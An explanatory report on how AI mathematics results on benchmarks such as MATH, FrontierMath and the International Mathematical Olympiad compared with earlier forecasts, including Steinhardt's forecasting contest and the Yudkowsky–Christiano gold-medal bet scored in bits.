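# AI results in advanced mathematics that came sooner than experts and developers expected

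## The tests, and how a forecast is scored

Language models are computer programs that learn from very large amounts of text to continue a passage. With further training, they can answer questions, write code and solve mathematics problems. Their mathematics improved fast. On 20 December 2024 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, presented o3, which scored about 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and up to 87.5% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, each announced that a language model had reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the yearly world championship for school students.

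Plenty of people said afterwards that they had not expected these results so soon. ARC Prize, which organises the puzzle test, called the jump in o3's score surprising in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) and wrote that everyone's intuitions about AI would need an update. How surprising the results were depends on who had expected what, and when, which is hard to judge without knowing what the tests demand.

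### Six tests

In the announcement reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, Alexander Wei of OpenAI ranked four of the tests by the time a top human needs per problem: about 0.1 minutes for GSM8K, 1 minute for MATH, 10 minutes for AIME and 100 minutes for the IMO. These are round numbers from a company presenting its own result, but the IMO figure is about right, since contestants get 90 minutes per problem.

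GSM8K is the easiest of the tests. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced it as a set of about 8,500 school word problems written by people, on subjects such as sharing cookies or selling milk. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle school student should be able to solve them all.

The MATH benchmark is much harder. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced it as a set of 12,500 problems from American high school contests, sorted into seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. One of the easier problems asks how many different groups of two marbles Tom can choose if he has a red, a green, a blue and three identical yellow ones. (Two yellows make one group and two different colours make six, so the answer is 7.) The model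 puts its final answer in a marked box, and a program compares it with the stored answer. Hendrycks and colleagues also gave 20 problems to six university students, who had an hour and no calculator. A student who disliked mathematics got 8 right, while a three-time IMO gold medallist got 18 and made arithmetic errors on the other two.

Some of the MATH problems come from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), and Hendrycks and colleagues gave those the highest difficulty rating. The AIME is a three-hour exam of fifteen problems for students who did well in an earlier round. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can mark it instantly, which makes each year's new exam a convenient test for AI.

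No program can mark the IMO that way, because contestants write complete proofs, which human markers score against an agreed scheme. The IMO's *Regulations* set two sessions of four and a half hours on consecutive days, with three problems in each. Each problem is worth seven points, for a total of 42, and the last problem of each day is usually the hardest. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published an essay shortly before the 2025 contest saying that even when a problem has a number as its answer, a contestant who finds the number but proves nothing gets at most one point.

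The score needed for gold changes from year to year. From 2021 to 2025 it was 24, 34, 32, 29 and 35 (IMO, *Results*). After marking, the Jury of team leaders decides how many medals to give. The rules limit medals to half the contestants, unless two thirds of the Jury vote for more, and set a ratio of roughly 1:2:3 for gold, silver and bronze, so about one contestant in twelve wins gold. *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices* (Myers, 2026) explains that since 2015 the Jury has voted using charts of how many medals each choice would produce, without seeing the scores behind them, so that leaders cannot easily favour their own teams.

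Because of that spread, someone forecasting "gold" in 2021 could not know whether it would mean 24 points, a little more than three complete solutions, or 35, exactly five. Epoch AI also called medals a fickle measure because the cutoff depends only on how human contestants do, and problems that are hard for humans are not necessarily hard for machines. In this report, a system is gold-medal-level if it scores at or above that year's human cutoff, whether or not the official markers graded it. The Olympiad is now saturated, meaning that it can no longer separate the best systems from one another. AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* (2026) reported that models from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu got full marks in July 2026.

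FrontierMath tests mathematics beyond school level. Epoch AI commissioned several hundred new problems from mathematicians and has kept nearly all of them unpublished to keep the solutions out of models' training data. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the right branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take days. Each problem has a definite answer, often a whole number, which the model submits as a short piece of Python code. The model may reason at length and run programs first, but only the final answer is scored, as right or wrong. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes Tiers 1 to 3 as ranging from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones for an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 as research-level mathematics.

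Older FrontierMath scores are harder to interpret for two reasons. OpenAI paid for the benchmark's development and has exclusive access to part of it. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a corrected version after finding errors in 42% of the problems, so every earlier score comes from a flawed set.

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, designed ARC-AGI to measure how well a person or a machine copes with an unfamiliar task. It is not a mathematics test, but it is included here because OpenAI announced o3's results on both benchmarks on the same day. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, a "before" and an "after", and then a "before" on its own. The solver has to work out the rule and draw the missing grid, up to 30 cells on a side, with every cell correct. In a tiny example from ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide*, each "before" is a two-by-two grid with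 one coloured cell and three blank ones, and each "after" has all four cells in that colour. The solver then gets a grid with one cell in a new colour and has to fill the whole grid with it. Real puzzles use the same format with much less obvious rules, and no two share a rule, so practice should be of little use.

### Reasoning models and what they hand in

A reasoning model, such as o3, is a language model that its developer has trained further, by reinforcement learning, to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. In outline, the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each final answer, and the training makes the chains that ended in a correct answer more likely. In 2021 the evidence on whether writing out the steps helped was mixed. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a model to give GSM8K answers with no working, its score dropped from 20.6% to 5.2%, but Hendrycks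 and colleagues found that their models did slightly worse on MATH when they wrote a solution before answering. In Scientific American's 2025 article *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI*, the mathematician Ken Ono describes giving a PhD-level problem to o4-mini, another OpenAI reasoning model. He says it spent two minutes on the related literature, tried a simpler version of the question, and had the full solution within about ten minutes.

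Test-time compute is the computation a model uses to answer a question after its training has ended, either by thinking longer or by making many attempts in parallel. In an early study, Cobbe and colleagues had a model write 100 solutions to each problem and a second model, the verifier, pick the one most likely to be correct. This helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger. Scores fell beyond roughly 400 attempts, probably because the larger sets contained more wrong solutions that the verifier rated as correct. The o3 preview that ARC Prize tested in December 2024 scored 75.7% with 6 attempts per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. A forecast of a model's score is therefore incomplete unless it specifies how much computation the model may use.

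The form of the solution matters as much as the budget. A final answer, like the 7 in the marble problem, is easy to check, but it can be right by luck or through faulty reasoning. A proof in ordinary language has to convince a reader at every step, and checking one takes an expert's time. Proof-writing is therefore a hard-to-verify task, meaning that no simple automatic check can mark the result right or wrong, so the training described above suits short answers much better than proofs. Epoch AI made this point just before the 2025 Olympiad, when general-purpose language models could do well on short-answer contests but still struggled to write proofs.

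A formal proof avoids the marking problem because it is written in a language such as Lean, in which a computer can check every step. But people state problems in words, so somebody has to translate them into code. Google DeepMind's silver-medal entry of 2024 used formal proofs. Experts translated the problems by hand, and the computation took two to three days. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that the 2025 entry worked from the official problems and produced its proofs in English within the contest's four and a half hours. Human markers then had to read those proofs.

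In some research problems, the task is to construct an object with certain properties, which may be very hard to find even though a program can check it quickly. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a collection of unsolved problems chosen because their solutions are hard to find but easy to check.

### Remarks, probabilities and private estimates

People express expectations about AI in very different forms, and most of them are hard to hold against a result.

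Benchmark makers usually comment on how hard their problems will be for AI. Epoch AI described its Tier 4 problems as hard enough for some to remain "potentially" unsolved by AI "for decades". *AI co-mathematician* (2026) quotes that description and then reports that the system of the same name solved 23 of the 48 non-public problems, on the uncorrected set. That score doesn't refute the description, which covers only "some" of the problems, and even a score of 47 out of 48 wouldn't. Cobbe and colleagues were more exact in 2021, when they extrapolated that a model would need 10^16 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to solve 80% of GSM8K. But that figure assumed their basic training method and a single attempt per problem, and they gave no date or probability. Remarks like these show what informed people thought was difficult, but not how confident they were.

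Surprise expressed after the event is even weaker evidence. Ono told Scientific American that he "was not prepared" for a model like o4-mini, and there is no reason to doubt him, but he had not made a numerical forecast beforehand.

Developers' private estimates ought to be the best informed, because the people who train a model see its scores months before anyone else. Outsiders rarely learn of these estimates until the result is public. By then the developers may remember them differently, and the company chooses what to disclose. Companies may also be selective about which results they publish. Epoch AI's essay allowed for the possibility that Google might publish a new Olympiad score only if it was impressive.

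Public forecasts are the only expectations that can be scored cleanly, because they give a probability before the event, on a dated page, for an outcome that others can check. Even these can be hard to score if the wording is ambiguous. Shortly before the 2025 Olympiad, an Epoch AI essay gave a 60% chance that at least one language model would get three problems, "and thus either a bronze or silver medal". Language models then solved five and reached gold. The forecast came true if "three" meant "at least three", but failed if the medal was part of it. Forecasting tournaments try to prevent such disputes with resolution criteria, the written conditions for what counts, and a good part of the disagreement over AI forecasts concerns those conditions.

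### Surprise in bits

Once the outcome is clear, the logarithmic score turns a probability into a measure of surprise. A forecaster who gave probability p to what actually happened is surprised by

log₂(1/p) bits.

A forecaster who gave the outcome a 50% chance is surprised by 1 bit, and each further halving of the probability adds another bit. The surprise is 2 bits at 25%, 3.3 at 10%, 4.3 at 5% and 6.6 at 1%. It ranges from zero for a forecaster who was certain of the outcome to infinity for one who called it impossible.

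Suppose Ann gives an 80% chance of rain tomorrow and Ben gives 20%. It rains. Ann's surprise is log₂(1/0.8), or 0.32 bits, and Ben's is log₂(1/0.2), or 2.32 bits. The gap is 2 bits because Ann gave rain four times the probability Ben did, and log₂(4) is 2. If the day had stayed dry, their scores would have been swapped. A forecaster's score over several days is the sum of the daily bits, and a lower score is better.

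The score also rewards honesty. If Ann believes there is an 80% chance of rain and says so, she can expect an average score of 0.72 bits. If she says 99% to sound decisive, her score improves a little on wet days but is 6.6 bits on each dry one, and her expected average worsens to 1.34 bits.

Some questions have a number as their answer, such as a benchmark score on a given date. For these, the forecaster divides probability among ranges, and p is the probability assigned to the range that contains the result. Narrower ranges mean smaller probabilities and more bits for every forecaster, so forecast scores on these questions are comparable only between people who used the same ranges.

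One bad score is weak evidence that a forecaster is bad. Events to which a good forecaster gives a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, and each one that happens brings a penalty of 4.3 bits. Looking up old forecasts because a result was startling makes the evidence weaker still, since the search finds the one event in twenty that happened and misses the nineteen that didn't. AI results that arrived early are a sample selected in this way. A fair test of the forecasters would also count the questions on which progress came on time or late.

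## 2021 to 2022: the forecasts for the MATH benchmark

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, set up a forecasting contest that comes close to a fair test of this kind, because he chose the questions before anyone knew which answers would be surprising. Two of the six questions were about how much computation different countries and organisations would use for AI. The other four were about the best score any AI system would reach on a given benchmark. One of these benchmarks was MATH, which Steinhardt had helped create.

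MATH looked far out of reach at the time. The best published score was 6.9%, from a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with extra training in mathematics. The much larger GPT-3, without that training, scored at most 5.6%. Hendrycks and colleagues extrapolated that a model would need about 10^35 parameters to reach 40%, which they called impractical, and concluded that real progress would require new algorithms. Clark (2021), in *Import AI 240*, an issue of his AI newsletter, headlined his item on MATH "The unbeatable MATH benchmark", though he was partly joking, since he also listed four older benchmarks that had "melted". At least one person told Steinhardt's group that the dataset was pointless because models had no hope of solving it.

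### The forecasts of 2021

Steinhardt's group recruited forecasters through Hypermind, a prediction platform. For each benchmark, the forecasters gave a probability distribution for the best score as of 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Hypermind typically pays forecasters for accuracy, under a rule that, like the logarithmic score, rewards them for reporting the probabilities they believe.

The forecasters' prizes were small. Each question had a prize pool of $5,000 for all four years, so the 60 to 70 participants could expect about $80 each for their work on MATH. Only a tenth of the contest's money was for the first year. If it was split equally among the six questions, the June 2022 forecast for MATH was worth about $500 in total, or less than $10 per participant. The platform also limited how widely forecasters could spread their probabilities, so those who were very unsure had to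 enter a narrower range than they believed in.

The forecasters' central estimates for MATH were 12.7% in 2022, about 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Steinhardt thought this progress looked too fast, as he wrote in *Updates and Lessons from AI Forecasting*, published on his blog, Bounded Regret, on 18 August 2021. He was not sure that even the top of his own range for 2025 would have included 50%. The trend seemed to lead to 80% by about 2028, which struck him as "wild". Still, he assumed that the forecasters were right and he was wrong, and he raised his expectations for AI in general.

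Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who entered the contest, expected slower progress on MATH than the crowd did and thought Steinhardt was giving the crowd too much credit. Alexander Wei, then Steinhardt's PhD student and later a researcher at OpenAI, predicted 30% by July 2025 and thought everyone else was too optimistic. That forecast is known only because Wei recalled it in 2025, when he announced OpenAI's Olympiad result. It is probably accurate, since people seldom invent bad forecasts of their own, but he gave no probabilities, so nobody can score it in bits.

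### Minerva

On 29 June 2022, one day before the first deadline, Google researchers published Minerva, a model that scored 50.3%. According to Planned Obsolescence's *Language models surprised us*, a 2023 review of such forecasts, the Hypermind forecasters had considered any score above 20% extremely unlikely. The result fell above their 90% interval, so they had given a score that high a chance of at most about 5%, which makes the surprise at least 4.3 bits and probably much more. They had expected roughly this score in June 2025, three years later.

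In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) describe how they built Minerva from PaLM, Google's general language model with 540 billion parameters. They trained PaLM further on 26 billion tokens (short fragments of text), nearly all from mathematical web pages and scientific papers. They took care to keep the formulas, which earlier collections of web text had often lost. This training raised the model's score on MATH from 8.8% to 33.6%.

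The rest of the gain came from test-time compute. Minerva generated 64 solutions to each problem and submitted the most common final answer, which raised the score from 33.6% to 50.3%. Voting works because a problem usually has only one right answer but many possible wrong ones. If 20 of 64 attempts at the marble problem give the correct answer, 7, and the other 44 are split about evenly among 4, 6, 9, 10 and 12, the vote returns 7 even though most of the attempts are wrong.

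Hendrycks and colleagues were half right. Increasing size alone achieved little, since PaLM was 360 times the size of the GPT-2 model that had scored 6.9% and did only two points better. But a smaller version of Minerva, with 62 billion parameters, reached 43.4% with voting, at roughly a trillion-trillionth of the size they had extrapolated for 40%. The improvement came from suitable training text and voting, about 16 months after their paper.

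Lewkowycz and colleagues also tested davinci-002, a general-purpose model that OpenAI already offered to the public. It scored 19.1% with a single answer per problem and none of Minerva's special training. So by June 2022 a public model could score well above the 12.7% forecast, but nobody had published such a result, and the official record was still 6.9% because few people had tried to beat it. A forecaster in 2021 could have known that only a handful of models had been tested on MATH, which was a good reason for a much wider range.

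### Fast progress or poor forecasters?

Steinhardt discussed the forecasting error in a review that July and again in a workshop talk, *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (2022). In the review, he concluded that progress had been surprising, even after allowing for three possible reasons for the error: the prizes were too small to reward much effort, the platform forced the forecasters' ranges to be too narrow, and the forecasters may not have been very good.

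The second explanation, the limit on the width of a distribution, is the weakest. The limit made the tails too thin, but forecasters could still have chosen a central estimate higher than 12.7%. Lifland, who had complained about the limit from the start, later thought it about 90% likely that the 50.3% result would have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit.

Steinhardt had separately paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record and a particular interest in AI, to predict the MATH score in 2026. The group used a tool that allowed any probability distribution, and it put 50.3% at about its 75th percentile. That gave AI only about a one in four chance of beating 50.3% by 2026, and Minerva reached that score in 2022. Better forecasters would have come closer, but it's hard to believe that they would have predicted such a high score so soon.

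The first miss looked worse because of when Google happened to publish Minerva. If Google had published it two days later, the best published score at the deadline would have been 6.9%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The timing mattered only for the 2022 forecast. The forecast for June 2023 was about 21%, and Minerva would have more than doubled that if it had appeared at any time in the year before that deadline.

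Results exceeded the forecasts on three of the contest's four benchmarks, including MATH. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, the best system scored 67.5% against a forecast of 57.1%, which was also outside the 90% interval. MATH and MMLU, the two benchmarks with large misses, both test language models. On a video-recognition test, the result was 75.3% against a forecast of 73.0%. The fourth benchmark measures how well image classifiers withstand deliberate attempts to fool them. Progress there was slower than forecast, at 66.6% against 70.4%, which worried Steinhardt because he regarded this kind of robustness as a safety property.

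Steinhardt's most doubtful conclusion was that machine-learning researchers would have done even worse than the paid forecasters. He based this on his own low expectations and his impression that most colleagues expected less progress than he did. Wei's 30% forecast also supports the conclusion, but it comes from the same research group. Planned Obsolescence looked for advance predictions by other researchers and found none. In *AI Forecasting: Two Years In* (2023), Steinhardt largely reversed his conclusion. Experts who had made formal predictions in the meantime had done fairly well, and he suspected that his earlier impression came from hallway conversations, in which people weren't trying hard to be accurate.

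### The second year and after

In July 2022 Steinhardt spent an hour with his research group making his own forecast for June 2023. *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* (2022) sets out his working. A straight-line extension of the pace since March 2021 gave 85%. He guessed that progress would slow to about 60% of that pace, which gave 71%. A second estimate, based on a list of possible improvements such as more training data, better prompts and a better method than voting for choosing among answers, also came to about 71%. He then raised his forecast to 73% because the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, predicted 74%. Hypermind's forecasters predicted 64.1%.

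The result was 69.6%, from a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI researchers had trained further on mathematics. This was at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast, which would have been slightly more accurate if he had ignored the crowd. The same OpenAI paper described a method for picking the best of many answers that added about 10 points, but Steinhardt excluded it because its training had used data that the rules did not allow. He was judging a question he had also forecast, which he had called "a bit sketchy" beforehand. His dual role made little difference here, since a score near 80% would still have been within his range.

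The forecasters corrected themselves, at least on MATH. In 2021 the Hypermind crowd predicted a rise of 5.8 points, about 13% of the actual 43.4-point rise. In 2022 it predicted a rise of 13.8 points, about 72% of the actual 19.3-point rise, while Steinhardt and Metaculus overshot slightly. The table compares the original forecasts with those of Metaculus users in mid-July 2022, about two and a half weeks after Minerva appeared.

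| 30 June | Hypermind, 2021 | Metaculus, July 2022 | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 12.7% | – | 50.3% |
| 2023 | about 21% | 74% | 69.6% |
| 2024 | 31% | 83% | about 90% |
| 2025 | 52% | 88% | at least 94.8% |

The 2024 figure comes from Marginal Revolution's *AI trends relative to AI predictions* (2024), a short blog post from that June. The post describes the 2021 forecasters as researchers, but most of them were not, and the researchers on record, Steinhardt and Wei, had expected less progress than the forecasters did. The last figure is the official result of an older Metaculus question, Barnett's *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021), which resolved at 94.8% on 1 January 2025. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, had scored about 95% the previous September. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022), the source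 of the table's second set of forecasts, closed in June 2025 and still had no official answer that October.

Hypermind's forecasters adjusted on MATH but not on MMLU. In July 2022 their median forecast for MMLU was 72.5%, but the result a year later was 86.4%. Steinhardt had publicly warned them that 72.5% was too low, because combining the strengths of two existing models would already have given about 74%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, participants in a separate tournament that began in 2022 again set their forecasts for MATH too low, and superforecasters (people selected for an unusually accurate record) underestimated the results most.

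The Metaculus crowd's forecasts for 2024 and 2025 were also too low, by about seven points each. Near the top of the scale, seven points is a large difference, because a model that scores 88% gets 12 problems in a hundred wrong and one that scores 94.8% gets about 5 wrong. But the crowd made these forecasts two and three years ahead, and it had given a 25% chance that the 2023 score would be more than nine points above its median forecast. Misses of seven points are therefore ordinary forecasting error, unlike the 38-point miss for 2022.

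Having seen Minerva's result also helped the forecasters. Predicting the next step from 50%, with a list of obvious improvements available, is much easier than predicting the first step from 7%. The correction is good evidence that people can adjust once scores on a benchmark have started to rise, but only weak evidence that they would do better on a new benchmark where models still score close to zero.

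The later scores also depended on the rules. In August 2023, soon after the second deadline, a paper reported 84.3% for GPT-4 when it could write and run code. Forecasters disagreed about whether that should count. Some pointed out that human contestants may not use calculators, and that many AIME problems become far easier if a program can try all thousand possible answers. Others replied that a benchmark should measure what AI systems can do with the tools they have. By 2025 the argument no longer mattered much, because models without such tools had saturated MATH. Wei's forecast of 30% was about 65 points too low, and the crowd forecast, which he had thought too optimistic, was about 43 points too low.

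## 2021 to 2022: bets and tournament forecasts on Olympiad gold

In November 2021, two people put probabilities on an AI winning a gold medal at the International Math Olympiad. No AI system had a record at the Olympiad then, whereas the forecasters on MATH had a score to start from. About 2,900 other people later traded on the outcome in Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a play-money prediction market.

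### The exchange of November 2021

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks AI may become overwhelmingly powerful with little warning. Paul Christiano, who ran a safety team at OpenAI until 2021, expected a more gradual change, with years of unusually fast economic growth first. Their September 2021 debate on this drew a long comment thread when it appeared online that November. Christiano asked in the thread for predictions that could count for or against each of them. Otherwise, he said, in five years they would both still be claiming in hindsight that events had supported their own view.

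Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding predictions to bet on. Yudkowsky said he could hardly think of an advance that he considered 75% likely within five years and that Christiano would put at 25%. Theorem proving was a more promising subject. Yudkowsky suspected that it needed one good idea, as computer Go had before DeepMind's AlphaGo, and he would not have been surprised if an AI had won Olympiad gold in 2024. Christiano's first reaction was that gold was "significantly more than 5 years away". He guessed that in five years programs would solve about a tenth of the problems on the Olympiad's shortlist, excluding geometry and a type of inequality that can be solved by routine computation.

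When pressed for numbers, Christiano put the chance of gold at 1% for 2024, raised that to perhaps 2%, and then said less than 4% for the end of 2025. A reader pointed out that Metaculus users put the chance of gold by 2025 at about 8%, with a median date of 2039. Yudkowsky answered that his probability was "at least 16%", and explained later in the thread that he had found the Metaculus figure silly and doubled it.

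Christiano had been relying on his memory of competing at the 2008 Olympiad, so he went through the problems from 2011 to 2020 and imagined a very impressive theorem prover attempting each set. Gold looked out of reach in four of the ten years and difficult but possible in four more, but he could imagine a machine winning it in 2011 and 2015. He had also underestimated how often four complete solutions are enough for gold. An AI would get four tries from 2022 to 2025, and one of those years might be easy.

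He therefore raised his probability of gold to 8% and kept 4% for the harder feat of solving the single hardest problem in any of the four years. To avoid arguments later, he decided in advance that the hardest problem would be problem 6, unless problem 6 was geometry, or problem 3 was combinatorics (roughly, the mathematics of counting and arranging) and problem 6 was algebra. In those cases it would be problem 3. His estimate for gold rose from 1% to 8% within weeks, without any news about AI. Some of the increase came from the later deadline and most of the rest from reading old exam papers.

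### The IMO Grand Challenge

Both men took their definition of success from the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposal from researchers who work with the proof language Lean. A May 2021 message in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2021) dates the challenge's announcement to about a year and a half earlier. Under the proposed rules, the AI receives each problem in Lean and must return a formal proof that a computer can check within ten minutes. It has the same time limit as a human contestant and may use any amount of hardware, but it gets no partial credit and may not use the internet. Its developers must release it as open source before the first day of the contest.

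Yudkowsky called the open-source rule a "foolish little real-world obstacle" and left it out of his prediction, and Christiano didn't care about it either. They kept the time limit and the ban on partial credit. They dropped the Lean requirement less explicitly. In his February 2022 post, Christiano mentioned only the "time controls etc." of the Grand Challenge, but by 2025 he was accepting proofs in ordinary language and wrote that he and Yudkowsky had discussed this.

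That change mattered because the models OpenAI and Google DeepMind tried on the 2025 problems wrote their proofs in English. Few specialists had expected this. Jason Rute, who works on AI for theorem proving, told the Lean community in January 2023 that he had once been 99% sure the first computer solutions would be formal, but that Minerva had lowered his estimate to 80%. Daniel Selsam, the main force behind the Grand Challenge, changed his mind more completely. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard told the Lean community in November 2024 that Selsam had lost interest once he became convinced that informal proofs were the way forward, and that the Challenge was by then basically inactive.

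### What gold would show

In February 2022 OpenAI announced a theorem prover that had solved two Olympiad problems. This prompted Christiano to write down the predictions in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), along with what he would conclude from the outcome. No money was at stake.

Christiano wrote that an AI gold medal by 2025 might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. (Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.) It might also raise his probability of a hard takeoff, in which AI goes from modest to overwhelming ability very quickly, from 30% to 50%. He reasoned that an early gold would suggest that progress depends more on when people decide to put in the engineering effort and less on slow, steady growth in model size. He also thought it would be some evidence for Yudkowsky's general view that the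 future is hard to predict, and a sign that Christiano's own error bars were too narrow.

These are large updates to make from the result of a school contest. In odds, 25% is 1 to 3 and 40% is 2 to 3, so Christiano was treating gold by 2025 as twice as likely in a world that gets transformative AI by 2040 as in one that doesn't. By the same calculation, the change on hard takeoff implies a factor of about 2.3.

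Christiano wrote nearly as much about what the result would not show. He thought the bet would mostly test one of his intuitions about a field he had never worked in. It would provide little evidence about deep facts of intelligence, since he and Yudkowsky were hopeful about similar methods for proving theorems. It also couldn't test whether extending trends is a good way to forecast, or whether progress is smooth in fields with heavy investment, because theorem proving had almost no trend to extend and had attracted so little investment. They had looked for bets on those larger questions but found none that they disagreed about.

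Only a gold medal counted. Christiano thought bronze or silver was much more likely than gold, at perhaps 20%, but said that neither would change his mind about anything. If an AI won gold in some years without being able to solve the hardest problems, he would change his views in the same ways, but by less.

Yudkowsky counted an early gold as evidence for his view and very fast economic growth as evidence for Christiano's, and he called this a "pretty bare portfolio" of tests. He was more interested in how far ahead anyone can rule out an advance. He argued that sceptics who say something won't happen within five years are usually right, because any given milestone arrives in only one year, but that they tend to keep saying it until the milestone is two years away. He thought two years was about the limit for such confidence, except in the clearest cases, and asked Christiano whether he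 could see four years ahead. Christiano replied that it depended on how long and how solid the trend was, and he conceded that there was little evidence in this case.

Gold came three years and eight months after the exchange. The clearest public warning was Google DeepMind's silver medal, one year before the gold. This fits Yudkowsky's rule of thumb, though it is a single case.

### One bit against an eighth

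Gold would have surprised both men. Christiano's surprise would be log₂(1/0.08), or 3.64 bits, and Yudkowsky's log₂(1/0.16), or 2.64 bits. The difference is Yudkowsky's gain:

log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit.

If no AI won gold in time, Christiano would be the better forecaster, because he had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky had given it 84%. His gain would be

log₂(0.92/0.84) = 0.13 bits, or about an eighth of a bit.

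Christiano could gain so little because both men expected AI not to win gold, and being slightly more confident in what everyone expects earns little credit. He would have needed to win about eight such bets to make up for losing one.

The terms were still fair, because each man expected to come out slightly ahead by his own estimate. If the true chance of gold was 16%, Yudkowsky could expect to gain 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13, or about 0.05 bits on average. If it was 8%, Christiano could expect to gain 0.92 × 0.13 − 0.08 × 1, or about 0.04 bits. Over many bets of this kind, they would tie if about 12% of the unlikely events happened. But with expected gains this small, no one could expect to learn much from one bet, and Christiano wrote that a bigger portfolio would have been better.

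His post originally explained the bit as a change in how much people should listen to each of them. Someone who trusted them equally would give Yudkowsky twice Christiano's weight after a gold medal, or Christiano 1.1 times Yudkowsky's weight if none came. One reader objected that this was far too strong, since neither man had spent much time on the question, and proposed factors of about 1.05 and 1.005. He also said he would update more on a gold in 2022 than on one in 2025.

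Christiano mostly agreed. He replied that the factor of two would be right for two forecasters whose only record was this bet, but people had other evidence about him and Yudkowsky. He also said that the bet compared a few hours of thought by each of them, while people want to know whose general picture of AI is better. He moved the passage to a footnote and added that it would be reasonable not to update much either way.

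The objection is right about trust, but it doesn't change the score, because Yudkowsky gave the outcome twice the probability that Christiano did. Yudkowsky got his 16% by doubling a Metaculus forecast, and Christiano got his 8% from a few hours with old papers, so the one-bit difference in their scores is weak evidence about their theories of AI.

Christiano thought Yudkowsky might feel entitled to more than one bit and invited him to name a higher probability in advance, but Yudkowsky stayed at 16%. Several readers went higher. One posted 30%, and another thought most people working in deep learning would also be above 16%. The Manifold market opened shortly afterwards, and a commenter reported betting its price down from 58% to 40%, so its first traders were much more optimistic than either man.

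Another reader, a former jury member of a contest similar to the Olympiad, thought the forecasts of 8% for gold and 4% for solving the hardest problem were too close together. He wrote that a program built for routine geometry and certain kinds of equations might score 35 points by solving the five easiest problems of a year like 2015, while still being far from able to solve the hardest.

### How the bet ended

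The bet's loose wording caused trouble as the deadline approached. Yudkowsky had referred to "the technical capability existing by end of 2025", while Christiano had specified an AI built before the contest it was attempting. On Manifold, traders argued over whether a model released in early 2025 could win the bet by solving the 2024 problems, which it might have seen in training. Google DeepMind's silver medal had already raised similar questions. In the comments on *AI achieves silver medal standard*, one reader asked how a bet on silver would have resolved, since the system had exceeded the time limit and, he believed, people had given it the answers to some problems, so that it only had to prove them. He largely withdrew the second point after someone explained that the system seemed to generate its own candidate answers.

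Christiano posted detailed terms on Manifold some weeks before the 2025 Olympiad, and *Forecasting newsletter #6/2025* (2025) linked to them. He would concede after a credible public announcement that an AI built before 15 July 2025 had completely solved enough of that year's problems for gold. The proofs could be formal or in ordinary language. The AI had to find any numerical answers itself, finish each day's problems within the contest's time limit, and submit one proof per problem, which it could choose from many drafts. Nobody could adjust the system after seeing the problems, or run a hundred separate attempts and report the best one. A company could mark its own work if the result looked defensible. Christiano said he would have put the chance at about 10%, instead of 8%, under looser terms that allowed attempts on the 2025 problems until the end of the year.

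In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points, exactly the gold medal cutoff. Each solved five problems completely and scored nothing on problem 6, so neither total depended on partial credit. The market resolved to yes and Christiano confirmed the result, according to a later comment under his original post. Yudkowsky therefore won the one bit of epistemic credit at stake in their bet.

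The Grand Challenge remained unmet. Eric Wieser, a Lean developer, wrote in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025) that he didn't think anyone was claiming to have satisfied its conditions, especially the open-source one. Another member added that no Lean was involved either. If Yudkowsky and Christiano had kept all the original rules, these two results would not have decided the bet.

The event to which Christiano gave a 4% chance, an AI solving the hardest Olympiad problem, did not happen. Problem 6 in 2025 was combinatorics, so it counted as the hardest under his rule, and neither model solved it. Google DeepMind's system came closer in 2024. It solved problem 6, but that problem was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, so problem 3 counted as the hardest, and the system failed to solve it. Christiano earns very little credit for the forecast, since a forecaster who gives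 4% to an event that doesn't happen loses only 0.06 bits, and Yudkowsky gave no number to compare it with.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, called the result "not super clear cut" in *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025), because much of Christiano's doubt had been about the hardest problem, which went unsolved. But Christiano had stated the two predictions separately, and he lost the one on gold by his own terms. The unsolved problem matters more for his promised updates, because he had said he would change his mind less if AI won gold without solving the hardest problem. In *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), Epoch AI judged the five solved problems no harder than ones AI could already do, and the sixth much harder than anything any system had solved, which supports the smaller update.

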